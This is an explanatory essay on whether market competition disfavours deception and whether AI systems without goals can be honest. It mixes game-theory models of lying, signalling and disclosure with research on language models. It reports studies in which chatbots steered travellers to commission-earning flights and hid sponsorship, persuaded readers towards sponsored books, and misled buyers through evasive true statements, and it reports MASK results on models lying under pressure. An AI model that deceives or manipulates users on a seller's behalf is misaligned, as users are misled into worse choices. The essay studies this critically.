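# Whether competition disfavours deception, and whether AI systems without goals can be honest

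## What are deception, honesty, equilibrium and goals?

To deceive someone is to cause them to believe something false. Philosophers have long argued over how deception differs from lying, and economists study it in markets, where sellers tend to know more than buyers. AI researchers study it too, now that hundreds of millions of people take advice from chatbots. Some people expect competition to keep advisers honest, because customers should leave an adviser who misleads them for one who does not. Others put their hope in AI systems without goals, which would have nothing to gain by misleading anyone.

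### An adviser on commission

Suppose a travel company runs a chatbot that recommends flights, and certain airlines pay the company a commission on each ticket. A traveller asks for a flight on a fixed date without knowing which flights are available. Two flights fit, but only the one that costs nearly twice as much would earn the company a commission.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 23 language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) in this position. The company's standing instructions asked the model to favour the sponsoring airlines but did not require it. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. A poor recommendation becomes deceptive if the traveller comes away believing that the flight is the best available or that the adviser is neutral.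 In further tests the models rarely lied about the flights themselves, but they tended not to mention the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 failed to disclose it 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue, after secretly marking a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. When a search page ranked those titles higher, 22.4% of readers picked one. When a chatbot was instructed to persuade readers to choose them, 61.2% did, and fewer than one in four of those readers noticed any bias. When the researchers also warned readers in advance and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still picked one, a drop too small to be statistically significant. A chatbot instructed to hide its intent did worse, at 40.7%. Most of the seller's gain came from persuasion,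 which an openly sponsored agent could also have used.

Agents that speak for a seller are already on the market. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began testing "Sponsored Agents", which talk to users who have clicked on an advertisement, according to its *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Resident's *OpenAI Is Turning ChatGPT Ads Into Conversations* (2026) retells the example of a shopper asking one whether a dining table will fit a particular room. OpenAI builds the closely related "business agents" from instructions and product data that the seller supplies, according to Digiday's *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation*. The sponsored conversations are labelled and kept separate from ChatGPT's own answers, which advertisements do not influence, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The flight adviser on commission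 is therefore a laboratory case rather than a description of ChatGPT, though the seller's agent resembles it more closely. According to *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026), the seller's agent has the job of helping the merchant, while a general assistant has the job of helping the user decide well. The two jobs coincide when the product suits the buyer but can conflict when it does not.

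The travel company's chatbot raises the two questions that the rest of the discussion addresses. Would competition from other companies make it unprofitable to mislead the traveller? And would the chatbot be honest if it had no goals at all, not even making sales?

### Lying, deceiving, withholding and being mistaken

A lie, on the most widely accepted definition, is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that the person believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives this definition and a long list of objections to it. The economist Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, uses a definition that leaves out intention. In his model, a sender who knows something sends a message to a receiver, who then acts. The message has an accepted meaning, which is a claim that the truth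 is in some set of possibilities. The message is a lie if the truth is outside that set.

Suppose the cheapest fare is $200, and the traveller knows only that it is $200, $300 or $400. "The cheapest fare is $400" is a lie. "The cheapest fare is $200" is what Sobel calls the whole truth. "The cheapest fare is at most $300" is withholding, because it is true but doesn't tell the traveller whether the fare is $200 or $300.

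Whether a message deceives depends on what the receiver comes to believe. Sobel counts a message as deceptive if it leaves the receiver's beliefs farther from the truth than another available message would have. A lie that the traveller ignores therefore deceives no one. A speaker can also deceive with true statements. In a simulated sale from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), a language model playing a shop's support agent dodged a buyer's questions about a laptop's screen and portability and offered vague praise instead. The buyer ended up with false beliefs about the laptop, although the agent had told no direct lie. Two measures of deception that relied on clearly false claims gave the conversation a score of zero. Only a comparison of the buyer's beliefs with the laptop's real specifications revealed the deception.

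Withholding is harder to place. Someone who does not know the capital of Estonia is ignorant, and someone who thinks it is Riga is mistaken, and many philosophers would say that only the second person can be a victim of deception. Sobel's definition is broader, because a vague answer can leave beliefs farther from the truth than an exact one. The narrower usage is the more convenient for what follows: an adviser who keeps quiet about a price has withheld it, and has deceived the traveller only if the traveller then assumes something false about the price. (Philosophers also disagree about whether a deceiver must intend the false belief, which matters a good deal for machines.)

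A speaker can also say something false without lying. Honesty is reporting what one believes, and truthfulness is saying what is true. If the flight chatbot works from an out-of-date list and reports a fare of $200 that has since risen to $300, it is honest but untruthful. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example of a dishonest statement that is true, from a story by Jean-Paul Sartre. To mislead his captors, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War tells them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there.

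In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy and honesty separately in language models. They first put a model in a situation that rewarded a false answer, such as writing a press statement for an employer with something to hide. They then asked it about the same matter several times in neutral terms and treated a consistent answer as its belief. They counted a statement that contradicted this belief as a lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The researchers designed the situations to tempt the models, so the rates of lying are weak evidence about everyday use, and the models date from early 2025 or before. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a well-informed adviser is honest.

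### Nash equilibrium, and two claims that are easy to confuse

Now the travel company has a rival, and each company decides whether its chatbot will be honest or will mislead. The table gives each company's daily profit in thousands of dollars, with company A's figure first. The numbers are invented.

| | B is honest | B misleads |
|---|---|---|
| **A is honest** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A misleads** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

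In this example, if only one company misleads travellers, it wins customers from its honest rival. If both do, neither gains an advantage over the other, and some travellers stop using chatbots and phone the airline instead.

If B is honest, A earns 3 by being honest and 4 by misleading. If B misleads, A earns 1 by being honest and 2 by misleading. A therefore earns more by misleading whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both mislead and each earns 2. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing only its own. Both companies would prefer the top left cell, where each earns 3, but it is not an equilibrium because either company could earn 4 by misleading while the other stayed honest.

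People who say that deception "doesn't pay" may mean that it is inefficient, leaving someone worse off than necessary with no gain to anyone else, or that it is unprofitable for the deceiver. In the table, deception by both companies is inefficient, because each company gets 1 less than if both were honest, and the travellers get worse advice. Yet misleading travellers is the profitable choice for each company, whatever the other does. Showing that everyone would be better off without deception therefore gives no single company a reason to stop.

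The result changes if travellers quickly find out when a chatbot has misled them, so that a company misleading alone loses customers to its honest rival. The 4 and the 1 then swap places in the two cells where the companies differ. If B is honest, A now earns 3 by being honest and 1 by misleading, and if B misleads, A earns 4 by being honest and 2 by misleading. Both companies therefore choose honesty, even though the other two cells are unchanged and deception by both is as wasteful as before. Whether competition disfavours deception thus depends on how customers respond to a company that deceives while its rival does not, and general remarks about the harm lies do to society cannot settle it.

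### Many traders and a few rivals

"Competition" has two meanings in economics as well. In a large market for wheat, thousands of farmers sell to many millers, and a farmer with fifty tonnes cannot move the price by holding them back. Each trader takes the price as given and decides how much to buy or sell. If farmers want to sell more at that price than millers want to buy, the price falls until the two amounts match. Economists call this a competitive equilibrium, in which supply equals demand and no trader is large enough to move prices.

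Unlike the wheat farmer, each of two large travel companies can change the other's profit, so each has to work out what the other will do. The same goes for two advisers trying to win over one listener, because what the first can get away with saying depends on what the second will say in reply. A result about markets with many small traders may fail for a handful of rival advisers, and vice versa, so anyone who claims that competition makes people honest has to say which kind of competition they mean.

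### Private information and commitment

Neither kind is much use for understanding lying unless someone has private information, which is something relevant that one party knows and another cannot observe. For example, the travel company knows which airlines pay commission, but the traveller does not. Sobel shows that no equilibrium contains deception if everyone can see everything. When the sender has information that the receiver lacks, deception can survive even though both sides are responding as well as they can to each other and the receiver is drawing the correct statistical inferences from each message.

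One remedy is commitment. A party has committed itself when a rule binds it in advance, so that it cannot break the rule later or would lose too much by doing so. A travel company that says its chatbot ignores commissions has only made an announcement, but it partly commits itself if it signs a contract to refund every traveller whom the chatbot misleads. OpenAI's statement that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers is a commitment to the extent that breaking it would cost the company more than it brought in. Even a perfect rule against lying leaves a sender free to withhold information, as in the games economists often study where the penalty for a false statement is so heavy that no sender would make one.

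### Optimisers, goals and the link between the two questions

An optimiser is a process that searches for whatever scores highest on some measure, such as a program that goes through a list of flights and returns the cheapest. A goal is a preferred state of the world that a system's outputs serve to bring about, because training or search has selected them for that effect. The flight program is an optimiser without a goal. It scores only fares, and what the traveller does with the answer doesn't affect the score. If it were retrained to return whichever flight travellers are most likely to buy, it would have a goal, because its outputs would be selected for producing purchases.

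*Truthful AI* (2021) defines an AI "lie" without referring to beliefs or intentions, as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards making it true. A false statement meets this definition if, in slightly different circumstances, it would change with what benefits the speaker and hardly at all with the facts. An early language model that rambled made plenty of false statements, but nothing had selected them to be believed, and most did little harm. Retraining a system to maximise clicks or sales is more dangerous, because the system might come to produce falsehoods that persuade people, perhaps without its developers knowing.

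We should expect deception where something selects outputs for their effects on an audience and creating a false belief is rewarded. Competition can change whether it is rewarded, turning the first table above into the second or the second into the first. Removing a system's goals is meant to remove the selection, so that no output is there because of what it makes people do. One candidate for a system without goals is a predictor, whose only output is a probability that a statement is true.

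Selection can also happen outside the system, which is a difficulty for the second approach. *Truthful AI* describes a company spokesperson who tells the public something that she believes but her colleagues know to be false. She is honest, but the company has still deceived the public. A travel company could do the same with a chatbot that has no goals, by giving it a list of flights that leaves out the cheap ones.

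## Can anyone be deceived when everyone expects deception?

In a Nash equilibrium, listeners respond as well as possible to what speakers actually do, so they know how often a claim is false and discount it accordingly. If every used-car dealer calls every car excellent, buyers learn to ignore the word, and it is unclear whether the dealers have deceived anyone. Zack Davis, in the blog post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, recalls an executive in *Moral Mazes*, a book about corporate managers, who asked, "if everyone knows that we're lying, is a lie really a lie?" If it isn't, deception lasts only until people catch on, and competition has little deception left to reduce.

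### A predator that copies a mating signal

Davis works through the puzzle with two imaginary species of firefly, one of which eats the other. A prey firefly explores a patch of forest that contains a potential mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and neither with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a prey firefly that sees a flash can be certain of finding a mate.

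Then a predator evolves the same flash. The first prey to see the flash still takes it as proof of a mate, so the probability it assigns to a predator being there drops from 1/6 to zero, even though one is. This is deception if creatures without intentions can deceive at all.

Over many generations the prey adapt. Suppose that every predator now flashes. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a flash comes from a mate:

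P(mate, given a flash) = (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3

| What the prey believes | Mate | Predator | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any flash | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| After a flash, before prey adapt | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After a flash, once prey have adapted | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

When a predator flashes at a prey firefly that has adapted, the prey doubles the probability it assigns to a predator, from 1/6 to 1/3. It considered a mate twice as likely as a predator before the flash, and it still does. The prey has learned from the flash only that the patch isn't empty, which is true.

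The prey are still worse off than before the copying began. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prey firefly's payoff is 1 for mating and −L for death. When only mates flashed, approaching every flash gave an average payoff of 1/3 per patch. Now it gives 1/3 − L/6. If L is 1, the prey get half the benefit they used to get from the signal. If L is more than 2, approaching a flash does more harm than good on average, so the prey should stay away, even though some flashes come from real mates. Correct beliefs limit the damage, since the prey can always ignore the signal, but they can't make it as reliable as it was.

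### Right on average, wrong about this one

A reader of Davis's post objected with a case in which a lie works on a listener who knows the exact odds. In a town of 100 people, 49 are good and never lie, 49 are evil and never lie, and two are evil and do lie. You ask a stranger there, "Are you good?" Of the 100 people, 51 would answer yes, and 49 of those would be telling the truth, so a yes should raise your probability that the stranger is good from 49% to about 96%. If the stranger is one of the liars, the lie has worked as intended, even though you reasoned correctly.

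The lie works because most evil people in the example are honest. Another reader thought it more natural to suppose that all evil people would lie, in which case everyone would answer yes and you would stay at 49%. So the executive's argument holds for a claim that people make whether or not it is true, like the dealers' "excellent", but fails for a claim that is usually true, because the honesty of most people who make it gives you reason to believe the occasional liar.

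### Sobel's definitions at work

Sobel distinguishes lying, deceiving and doing damage, which the executive conflates. A message is deceptive if it leaves the receiver's beliefs farther from the truth than another available message would have. Beliefs are farther from the truth, in Sobel's sense, if they are a mixture of the beliefs the other message would have produced and beliefs that assign the truth zero probability. A message does damage if another available message would have led to a better decision for the receiver.

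Whether a signal is deceptive depends on how it compares with what the sender could have signalled instead, whatever the listener believed beforehand. If a predatory firefly can only copy its prey's mating flash or stay dark, prey that have adapted to this would take darkness as proof that the patch is empty, so the flash leaves them closer to the truth. But if the predator also has a recognisable signal of its own, which would have given it away, copying the mating flash is deceptive even after the prey have adapted.

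One of Sobel's examples of lying and deception in equilibrium, borrowed from the economist Kristóf Madarász, can be adapted to a car sale with invented figures. A car is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and only the seller knows which. The seller gains 1 by calling the car sound, but pays a penalty of 4 if an inspection exposes a lie. Inspections cost some buyers more than others.

Suppose that half of all cars are faulty, and that sellers of sound cars tell the truth while sellers of faulty cars lie half the time. Out of every four cars, sellers call three sound, and two of those are. A buyer who hears "sound" therefore correctly assigns a probability of 2/3 to the car being sound. But if the car is faulty, the lie has lowered the buyer's probability that it is faulty from 1/2 to 1/3, when an honest answer would have made the buyer certain of the fault. The seller has deceived and harmed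 the buyer, even though the buyer knew how often sellers lie.

If inspections are cheap enough to be worthwhile for exactly a quarter of buyers, nobody gains by changing strategy. A lie then earns 1 and costs 4 × 1/4 = 1 on average, so the seller of a faulty car breaks even by lying. Complete honesty could not last, because if no seller ever lied, no buyer would pay for an inspection, and sellers could then lie without risk.

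Sobel also identifies two situations in which deception is impossible. In one, the receiver ignores the messages. In the other, senders who know different things always send different messages, so the receiver can work out the truth from what they say. The messages may still all be lies, as in what Sobel calls puffery, where sellers exaggerate and buyers correct for it exactly.

Some economists define deception more narrowly. Sobel quotes Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who count a belief as false only if it conflicts with the prior information and the sender's actual strategy. Deception in equilibrium is then impossible by definition, but the buyer of the faulty car is just as badly off.

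### Has the copied signal become true?

The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis agree with the executive about the fireflies, though not in general. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, they compare the copied flash to a shell game. A ball is under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find it empty. Your probability for each of the other two cups rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is also empty, so you have become more confident of something false, but nobody would say you had been misled. For prey that have adapted, the flash likewise rules out the empty patch. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the predator's signal was deceptive when the copying began and is merely "sneaky" at equilibrium.

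They then take a different game, from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, and describe an equilibrium in which a receiver is misled. In their version, females of an imaginary species are equally likely to be terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic. Terrestrial and amphibious females both do best by mating on the beach, but a male who knew their types would take terrestrial females to dry land and amphibious ones to the water. Terrestrial females signal "terrestrial" 7/9 of the time and "amphibious" 2/9 of the time, and amphibious females do the reverse. When an amphibious female signals "terrestrial", the male's probability that she is amphibious falls from 1/3 to 2/9. He is unsure enough to choose the beach, where he earns 8 for certain, over a gamble on 10 or nothing. No one can do better by changing strategy alone. An honest signal of "terrestrial or amphibious" would also have got him to the beach,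 so the example shows that a misleading signal can last, but not that it works better than a vague one.

Whether the firefly's flash is deceptive depends largely on what it means. If it means whatever the odds imply, it now means "mate or predator" and is true. *Propositional content in signalling systems* proposes instead that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium in which different senders signal differently. On that account the flash presumably still means "mate", and a predator that uses it sends a false signal however well the prey have adapted. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis have since moved the same way, with a new account of content on which mimicry does mislead and deceive the receiver. This seems the better description, since the predator copies the flash only because of what real mates use it for, though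 the prey lose the same amount under either description.

### Inflation that fools nobody

Puffery looks harmless by comparison, since everyone ends up with the right beliefs. Suppose job candidates report their own quality to employers, who pay each candidate according to their estimate of that quality. A candidate can inflate the report by any amount e, which takes e²/2 in effort (polishing, rehearsing, arranging flattering references). Employers can't see the inflation, but they subtract the amount they expect.

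Each extra unit of inflation raises the employer's estimate by 1, whatever the employer subtracts, and costs the candidate an extra e, where e is the amount of inflation so far. The candidate therefore inflates until e = 1. The employer can work this out, so they subtract 1 and estimate the candidate's quality correctly. Nobody has a false belief, but every candidate has spent 1²/2 = 1/2 without gaining anything.

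The table compares what a candidate whose true quality is 7 ends up with by inflating and by stopping, after subtracting the burden of any inflation.

| | Employers expect no inflation | Employers expect inflation of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate is honest** | 7 | 6 |
| **Candidate inflates by 1** | 7.5 | 6.5 |

When employers expect inflation, they read an honest report of 7 as an inflated 6. Inflating adds 0.5 in both columns, so everyone does it and ends up with 6.5, though they would all have 7 if everyone were honest and employers trusted them. Adding more rivals would not help, because the calculation does not depend on the number of candidates.

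Economists call this signal-jamming. The example is a simplified variant of Bengt Holmström's model of managers who try to impress the market with their ability. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, fixed some mathematical errors in Holmström's paper and found the results qualitatively unchanged.

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, applied the idea to company earnings. He showed that managers who care about the share price sacrifice the long term to raise current profits, even though it doesn't fool investors. He agreed with the economist Michael Jensen that investors would see through it, but Jensen had concluded that managers therefore had no reason to do it. Investors can't observe how much a manager has cut from, say, looking after clients, so they assume the usual amount. A manager who cuts nothing reports lower profits,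 which investors take as a sign of a weaker company.

The waste can be large. Suppose a manager will sell 5% of her shares at the current price, the discount rate is 10%, and the market puts half its weight on the latest earnings when forecasting future ones. By Stein's formula, she would give up hidden investments that return less than about 45%, although any return above 10% would be worth having. Jensen pointed out that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments, which seems to show that managers have no reason to hold back. Stein replied that prices would also rise if managers were rejecting too many projects, since only very good ones would survive to be announced.

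### When the discount is wrong for someone

Employers in the example recover the truth because every candidate inflates by the same amount. If half of them instead refuse to inflate and the other half, who find it easier, inflate by 2, the average inflation is 1. Subtracting 1 is right for the pool as a whole, but it rates each honest candidate 1 too low and each inflator 1 too high. Employers lose information, as the fireflies did, and the others' exaggeration harms the honest candidates.

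Something similar has happened to written job applications, though using AI to write one need not involve a lie. On Freelancer.com, where freelancers bid for short jobs, tailoring a proposal to the job used to take effort, and more capable workers tended to put in more. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found that employers once valued a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job as much as a $26 cut in price. After AI writing tools spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job.

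They then simulated the market without the signal. Employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers gained slightly, because wages fell by 5%. Most of the loss fell on workers with something good to signal.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the site after it launched its own AI proposal writer in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and it fell even for proposals written without the tool. Employers gave more weight to workers' records on the site, which may favour established workers over newcomers. Total hiring and wages did not detectably change over the following months, so Galdin and Silbert's simulation is best read as an estimate of the damage from losing the signal completely.

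The drop was smaller among employers who had not hired recently, perhaps because they were slower to notice that the proposals had changed. Listeners who fail to adjust are the most clearly harmed. In the inflation example, an employer who takes reports at face value overpays every candidate by 1. Sobel makes the same point about a market with some credulous listeners, who are still deceived by the message that sophisticated listeners correct for.

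Credulous employers also affect whether candidates want inflation to end. If all employers discount, every candidate would gain 1/2 from a ban on inflation. If a share s of employers are credulous and never learn to discount, candidates receive s more on average than they are worth, but inflating still costs them 1/2. Once s exceeds 1/2, candidates as a group gain from inflation and have reason to oppose the ban.

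## When does competition leave nothing to gain from lying?

Adding rivals does not stop job candidates from inflating their reports, but in a large market it leaves traders little to gain from misstating what a good is worth to them, because one trader among thousands can hardly move the price. This is a classic reason to expect competition to make people honest, and economists have worked out how quickly the incentive to lie shrinks as the number of traders grows. A separate argument, about facts that a seller can prove, relies on buyers treating silence as a bad sign.

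### Why a buyer understates

Suppose two people each have a concert ticket to sell and two others each want one. At the same time, the sellers each state the least they would accept and the buyers each state the most they would pay. An auctioneer sets the price at the third-lowest of the four figures. Sellers who asked for less than the price sell, and buyers who offered at least the price buy. *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) analyses this kind of market with m buyers and m sellers, for any m, where the price is the (m + 1)th-lowest figure.

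You value a ticket at $80. The sellers ask for $20 and $50, and the other buyer offers $70. If you honestly write $80, the price is $70 and you gain $10. If you write $60, your figure becomes the price and you gain $20. But if you write $45, the price is $50 and only the other buyer gets a ticket, so you miss one that you valued at $30 more than its owner did.

Understating is therefore a gamble, since you don't know the other figures when you choose yours. The sellers have no such gamble to consider. A seller trades only when the price is above their own figure, so that figure never sets the price they receive, and they may as well be honest. (Whether your $60 is a lie depends on what the auctioneer asked for. It is a lie if the question was what the ticket is worth to you, and an ordinary bid if the question was what you offer. The incentive is the same.)

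With one buyer and one seller, the best understatement is easy to find. Suppose the ticket is worth $80 to you, the seller's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and you are thinking of raising your offer from $40 to $41. The extra dollar wins you the ticket only if the seller's value lies between those two figures. That has a 1% chance and would gain you about $40, so it is worth about 40 cents on average. But there is a 40% chance that the seller's value is below $40, in which case you would have got the ticket anyway and the higher offer loses you a dollar. That is an average loss of 40 cents, which cancels the gain, so your best offer is $40, half of what the ticket is worth to you.

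More traders change the odds. Your offer is less likely to be the one that sets the price, and the other figures lie closer together, so a slightly low offer is more likely to drop you below somebody else. In the simplified calculation that Satterthwaite and Williams use to explain their result, an offer of a given size is m times as likely to win a ticket with its last dollar, relative to the chance of merely raising the price, as it is with one trader on each side. You stop raising your offer when

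(value − offer) × m = offer, which gives offer = value × m/(m + 1).

If every buyer follows this formula, nobody gains by departing from it. The last column of the table gives the share of the possible gains from trade that the market loses because buyers understate what the goods are worth to them.

| Buyers, and the same number of sellers | Offer from a buyer who values a ticket at $80 | Benefit lost |
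|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40.00 | 25% |
| 2 | $53.33 | 7.4% |
| 4 | $64.00 | 1.7% |
| 6 | $68.57 | 0.75% |
| 12 | $73.85 | 0.18% |

With 100 traders on each side, the same buyer understates by 79 cents. The buyer can still gain from misreporting, but hardly enough to justify working out the best figure.

### How fast the temptation fades

Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, had already shown something similar for a whole economy with many goods. Each consumer announces how much they would buy or sell at every price, and the announcements determine the competitive equilibrium. A consumer can generally gain from a false announcement, but the most that anyone can gain goes to zero as the number of consumers grows. This holds if the economy grows by adding copies of its existing consumers, or if it approaches an economy in which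 a small change in demand cannot make prices jump. Where prices can jump, one person's announcement might still make them do so. The result does not establish how many consumers are needed to make the gain small, or what happens when everyone misreports at once.

In *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* (1994), Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams answered both questions for the ticket market, including versions in which sellers can also influence the price and so overstate what they need. They proved that in any equilibrium, the amount by which a trader misreports shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, and the lost benefit at least as fast as 1/m². Doubling the number of traders thus roughly halves the size of the misreports and quarters the lost benefit, as in the last two rows of the table. The lost benefit falls faster because a small misreport can only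 prevent a deal between a buyer and a seller who value the ticket almost equally. In a bigger market, these lost deals are a smaller share of the possible deals, and each one loses less benefit.

The rate at which understatement shrinks as a market grows does not guarantee that it is small in any particular market. For the buyer who values a ticket at $80, Satterthwaite and Williams's general bound allows an understatement of up to $480/m, where m is the number of traders on each side. With 12 traders on each side, that is $40, while the understatement in the table is only about $6. The table's low figures for small markets depend on one convenient assumption about how values are spread, and other assumptions could give higher ones.

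Complete honesty is also easy to get, but it wastes some of the possible benefit from trade. If the auctioneer fixes the price at $50 in advance and holds a lottery whenever the numbers of willing buyers and sellers differ, nobody can gain by misreporting. But the lottery may give a ticket to someone who values it at $51 and turn away someone who values it at $95. Satterthwaite and Williams calculate that with 12 traders on each side this market loses 12.6% of the possible benefit, about 70 times as much as the market in which buyers understate. Someone who cares about waste should therefore prefer the market in which buyers lie a little. Satterthwaite and Williams later showed, in *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism* (2002), that no plausible set of rules drives the worst-case loss to zero at a faster rate than that market does.

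A large number of traders is not enough to remove the gain from lying. Suppose thousands of people bid for tickets and each winner pays their own bid. If bids above about $50 are winning, someone who values a ticket at $80 saves almost $30 by bidding just over $50, and another million bidders would not change that. In *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish (2019) classified mechanisms, the rules that turn people's reports into trades and payments, by whether large numbers remove the gain from lying. A mechanism is strategy-proof if honesty is each person's best choice whatever the others report. It is strategy-proof in the large if any gain from lying approaches zero as more people take part, provided that the others' reports are independent random draws and every possible report has some chance of occurring. Markets with a single price for everyone meet this weaker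 standard. Auctions in which winners pay their own bids do not, because each winner's bid still sets the price they pay, however many people take part.

Laboratory evidence supports the emphasis on influence over the price. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* found that prices still settled at the competitive level when traders knew everyone's values and costs. Giving traders market power consistently moved prices away from that level, whether or not they had that information.

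### One buyer and one seller

People who are selling a house or negotiating a salary often face a single counterpart, and they can't conjure up a crowd. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether cleverer rules could take its place. They wanted a mechanism with four properties:

- Each party does best by reporting honestly if the other does.
- Neither expects to lose by taking part, so both join voluntarily.
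- No outsider puts in money.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

They proved that no mechanism has all four properties if each party's value is private and could fall anywhere in some range, and the two ranges overlap.

Suppose the buyer values the object at $80 and the seller values it at $30. A broker could remove every reason to misreport by charging the buyer the seller's figure, $30, and paying the seller the buyer's figure, $80. Neither party's report then affects the price that party pays or receives, so both are honest and every worthwhile deal goes through. But the broker has to cover the $50 difference. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, the shortfall averages $16.67 per meeting, counting meetings where no deal is worth making, which equals the average value that trade creates. Myerson and Satterthwaite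 proved that no scheme with the other three properties can work with a smaller average subsidy.

Without a subsidy, under the best possible rules in this example, a deal goes through only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. One simple game achieves this. Each party names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. In the equilibrium that the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found, the buyer names two-thirds of their value plus $8.33, and the seller names two-thirds of theirs plus $25. A buyer with a value of $80 names $61.67 and a seller with a value of $30 names $45, so they trade at $53.33. But if the seller's value is $60, the seller names $65 and there is no trade, although one would have made the two $20 better off in total. Seven out of every 16 worthwhile deals fail this way. These are the least valuable deals,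 so the loss is about 16% of the total benefit, compared with 5.6% under the best rules for two buyers and two sellers.

An honest version of the game loses just as many deals as the version in which people exaggerate. Both parties could tell a broker their true values, and the broker could work out the prices they would have named and complete the deal only if those prices would have led to one. Neither party would have any reason to lie, because the broker already exaggerates for them. But the broker must commit to turning away some pairs who could both gain from trading. Economists call this equivalence the revelation principle, and it applies to every equilibrium of every bargaining game. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out getting both honesty and every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy.

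The theorem has exceptions. Suppose the seller's value is either $10 or $40 and the buyer's is either $0 or $30. Then "sell at $20 if both agree" has all four properties, but this no longer holds if there is even a small chance of the values in between. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, question a different assumption, that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however rich they are and whatever risks they face. They find that a buyer and seller can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough or if their wealth affects their choices enough, and that realistic levels of risk aversion can be enough.

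### What a crowd of traders doesn't know

In the ticket market, each trader privately knows what a ticket is worth to them, and learning this would not change anyone else's valuation. But many lies concern facts that matter to the listener. *On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies* considers producers whose market behaviour reveals some of their private information to everyone else. If there are only a few producers, each can shift prices by acting as though it knew something different, so a market in which prices reveal everything cannot last. Copying the economy many times also helps here, because each producer's information then adds little to what the others reveal. It is harder to design markets that make honesty worthwhile when one trader's information affects another's valuation, or when traders each want several units. *Double auction with interdependent values*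 constructs a mechanism that does so in both cases, for any number of buyers and sellers.

Having many people to ask helps in these cases because their reports can replace any one person's, but it doesn't help when only one person knows the fact. Other dealers can't tell you whether this dealer's car has a failing gearbox, and other travel companies may not know which airlines pay this one a commission. Economists have a different argument for facts like these, which works if the person who knows the fact can prove it.

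### Why silence gives a seller away

Suppose each seller has a product whose quality is a whole number from 0 to 100, with each score equally likely. An independent laboratory has given every seller a certificate with the correct score. A seller can show the certificate or withhold it, but cannot forge one. Buyers will pay a dollar for each point of quality they expect.

If nobody showed a certificate, buyers would pay $50 for everything. A seller with a score of 90 could then show the certificate and get $90, and everyone else with a score above 50 would also gain by showing theirs. Buyers who know this can work out that the remaining sellers have scores from 0 to 50, so they pay only $25 for a product without a certificate. A seller with a score of 40 would then also gain by showing the certificate.

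| Scores of the silent sellers | What buyers pay for silence | Who gains by showing a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | $50 | 51–100 |
| 0–50 | $25 | 26–50 |
| 0–25 | $12.50 | 13–25 |
| 0–12 | $6 | 7–12 |
| 0–6 | $3 | 4–6 |
| 0–3 | $1.50 | 2–3 |
| 0–1 | $0.50 | 1 |

After seven steps, only the seller with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by speaking, so buyers take silence to mean 0. Economists call this unravelling. The steps are stages of reasoning, so buyers and sellers who think them all through can go straight to the end. The process can't stop halfway, because in any group of silent sellers with different scores, the best seller's score is above the group's average. Buyers will pay only the average, so the best seller leaves the group by speaking.

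In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a more general version, in which a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can report any of them, precisely or vaguely, but cannot misreport them. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", Milgrom's term for assuming that the salesman is hiding the worst facts consistent with what he has said. A product said to score "at least 40" then sells for exactly $40. Likewise, if a chatbot that earns more from expensive tickets tells a traveller that the cheapest fare is "at most $300", the traveller should assume that the cheapest fare is the lowest possible. Grossman (1981) reached the same conclusion about full disclosure in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

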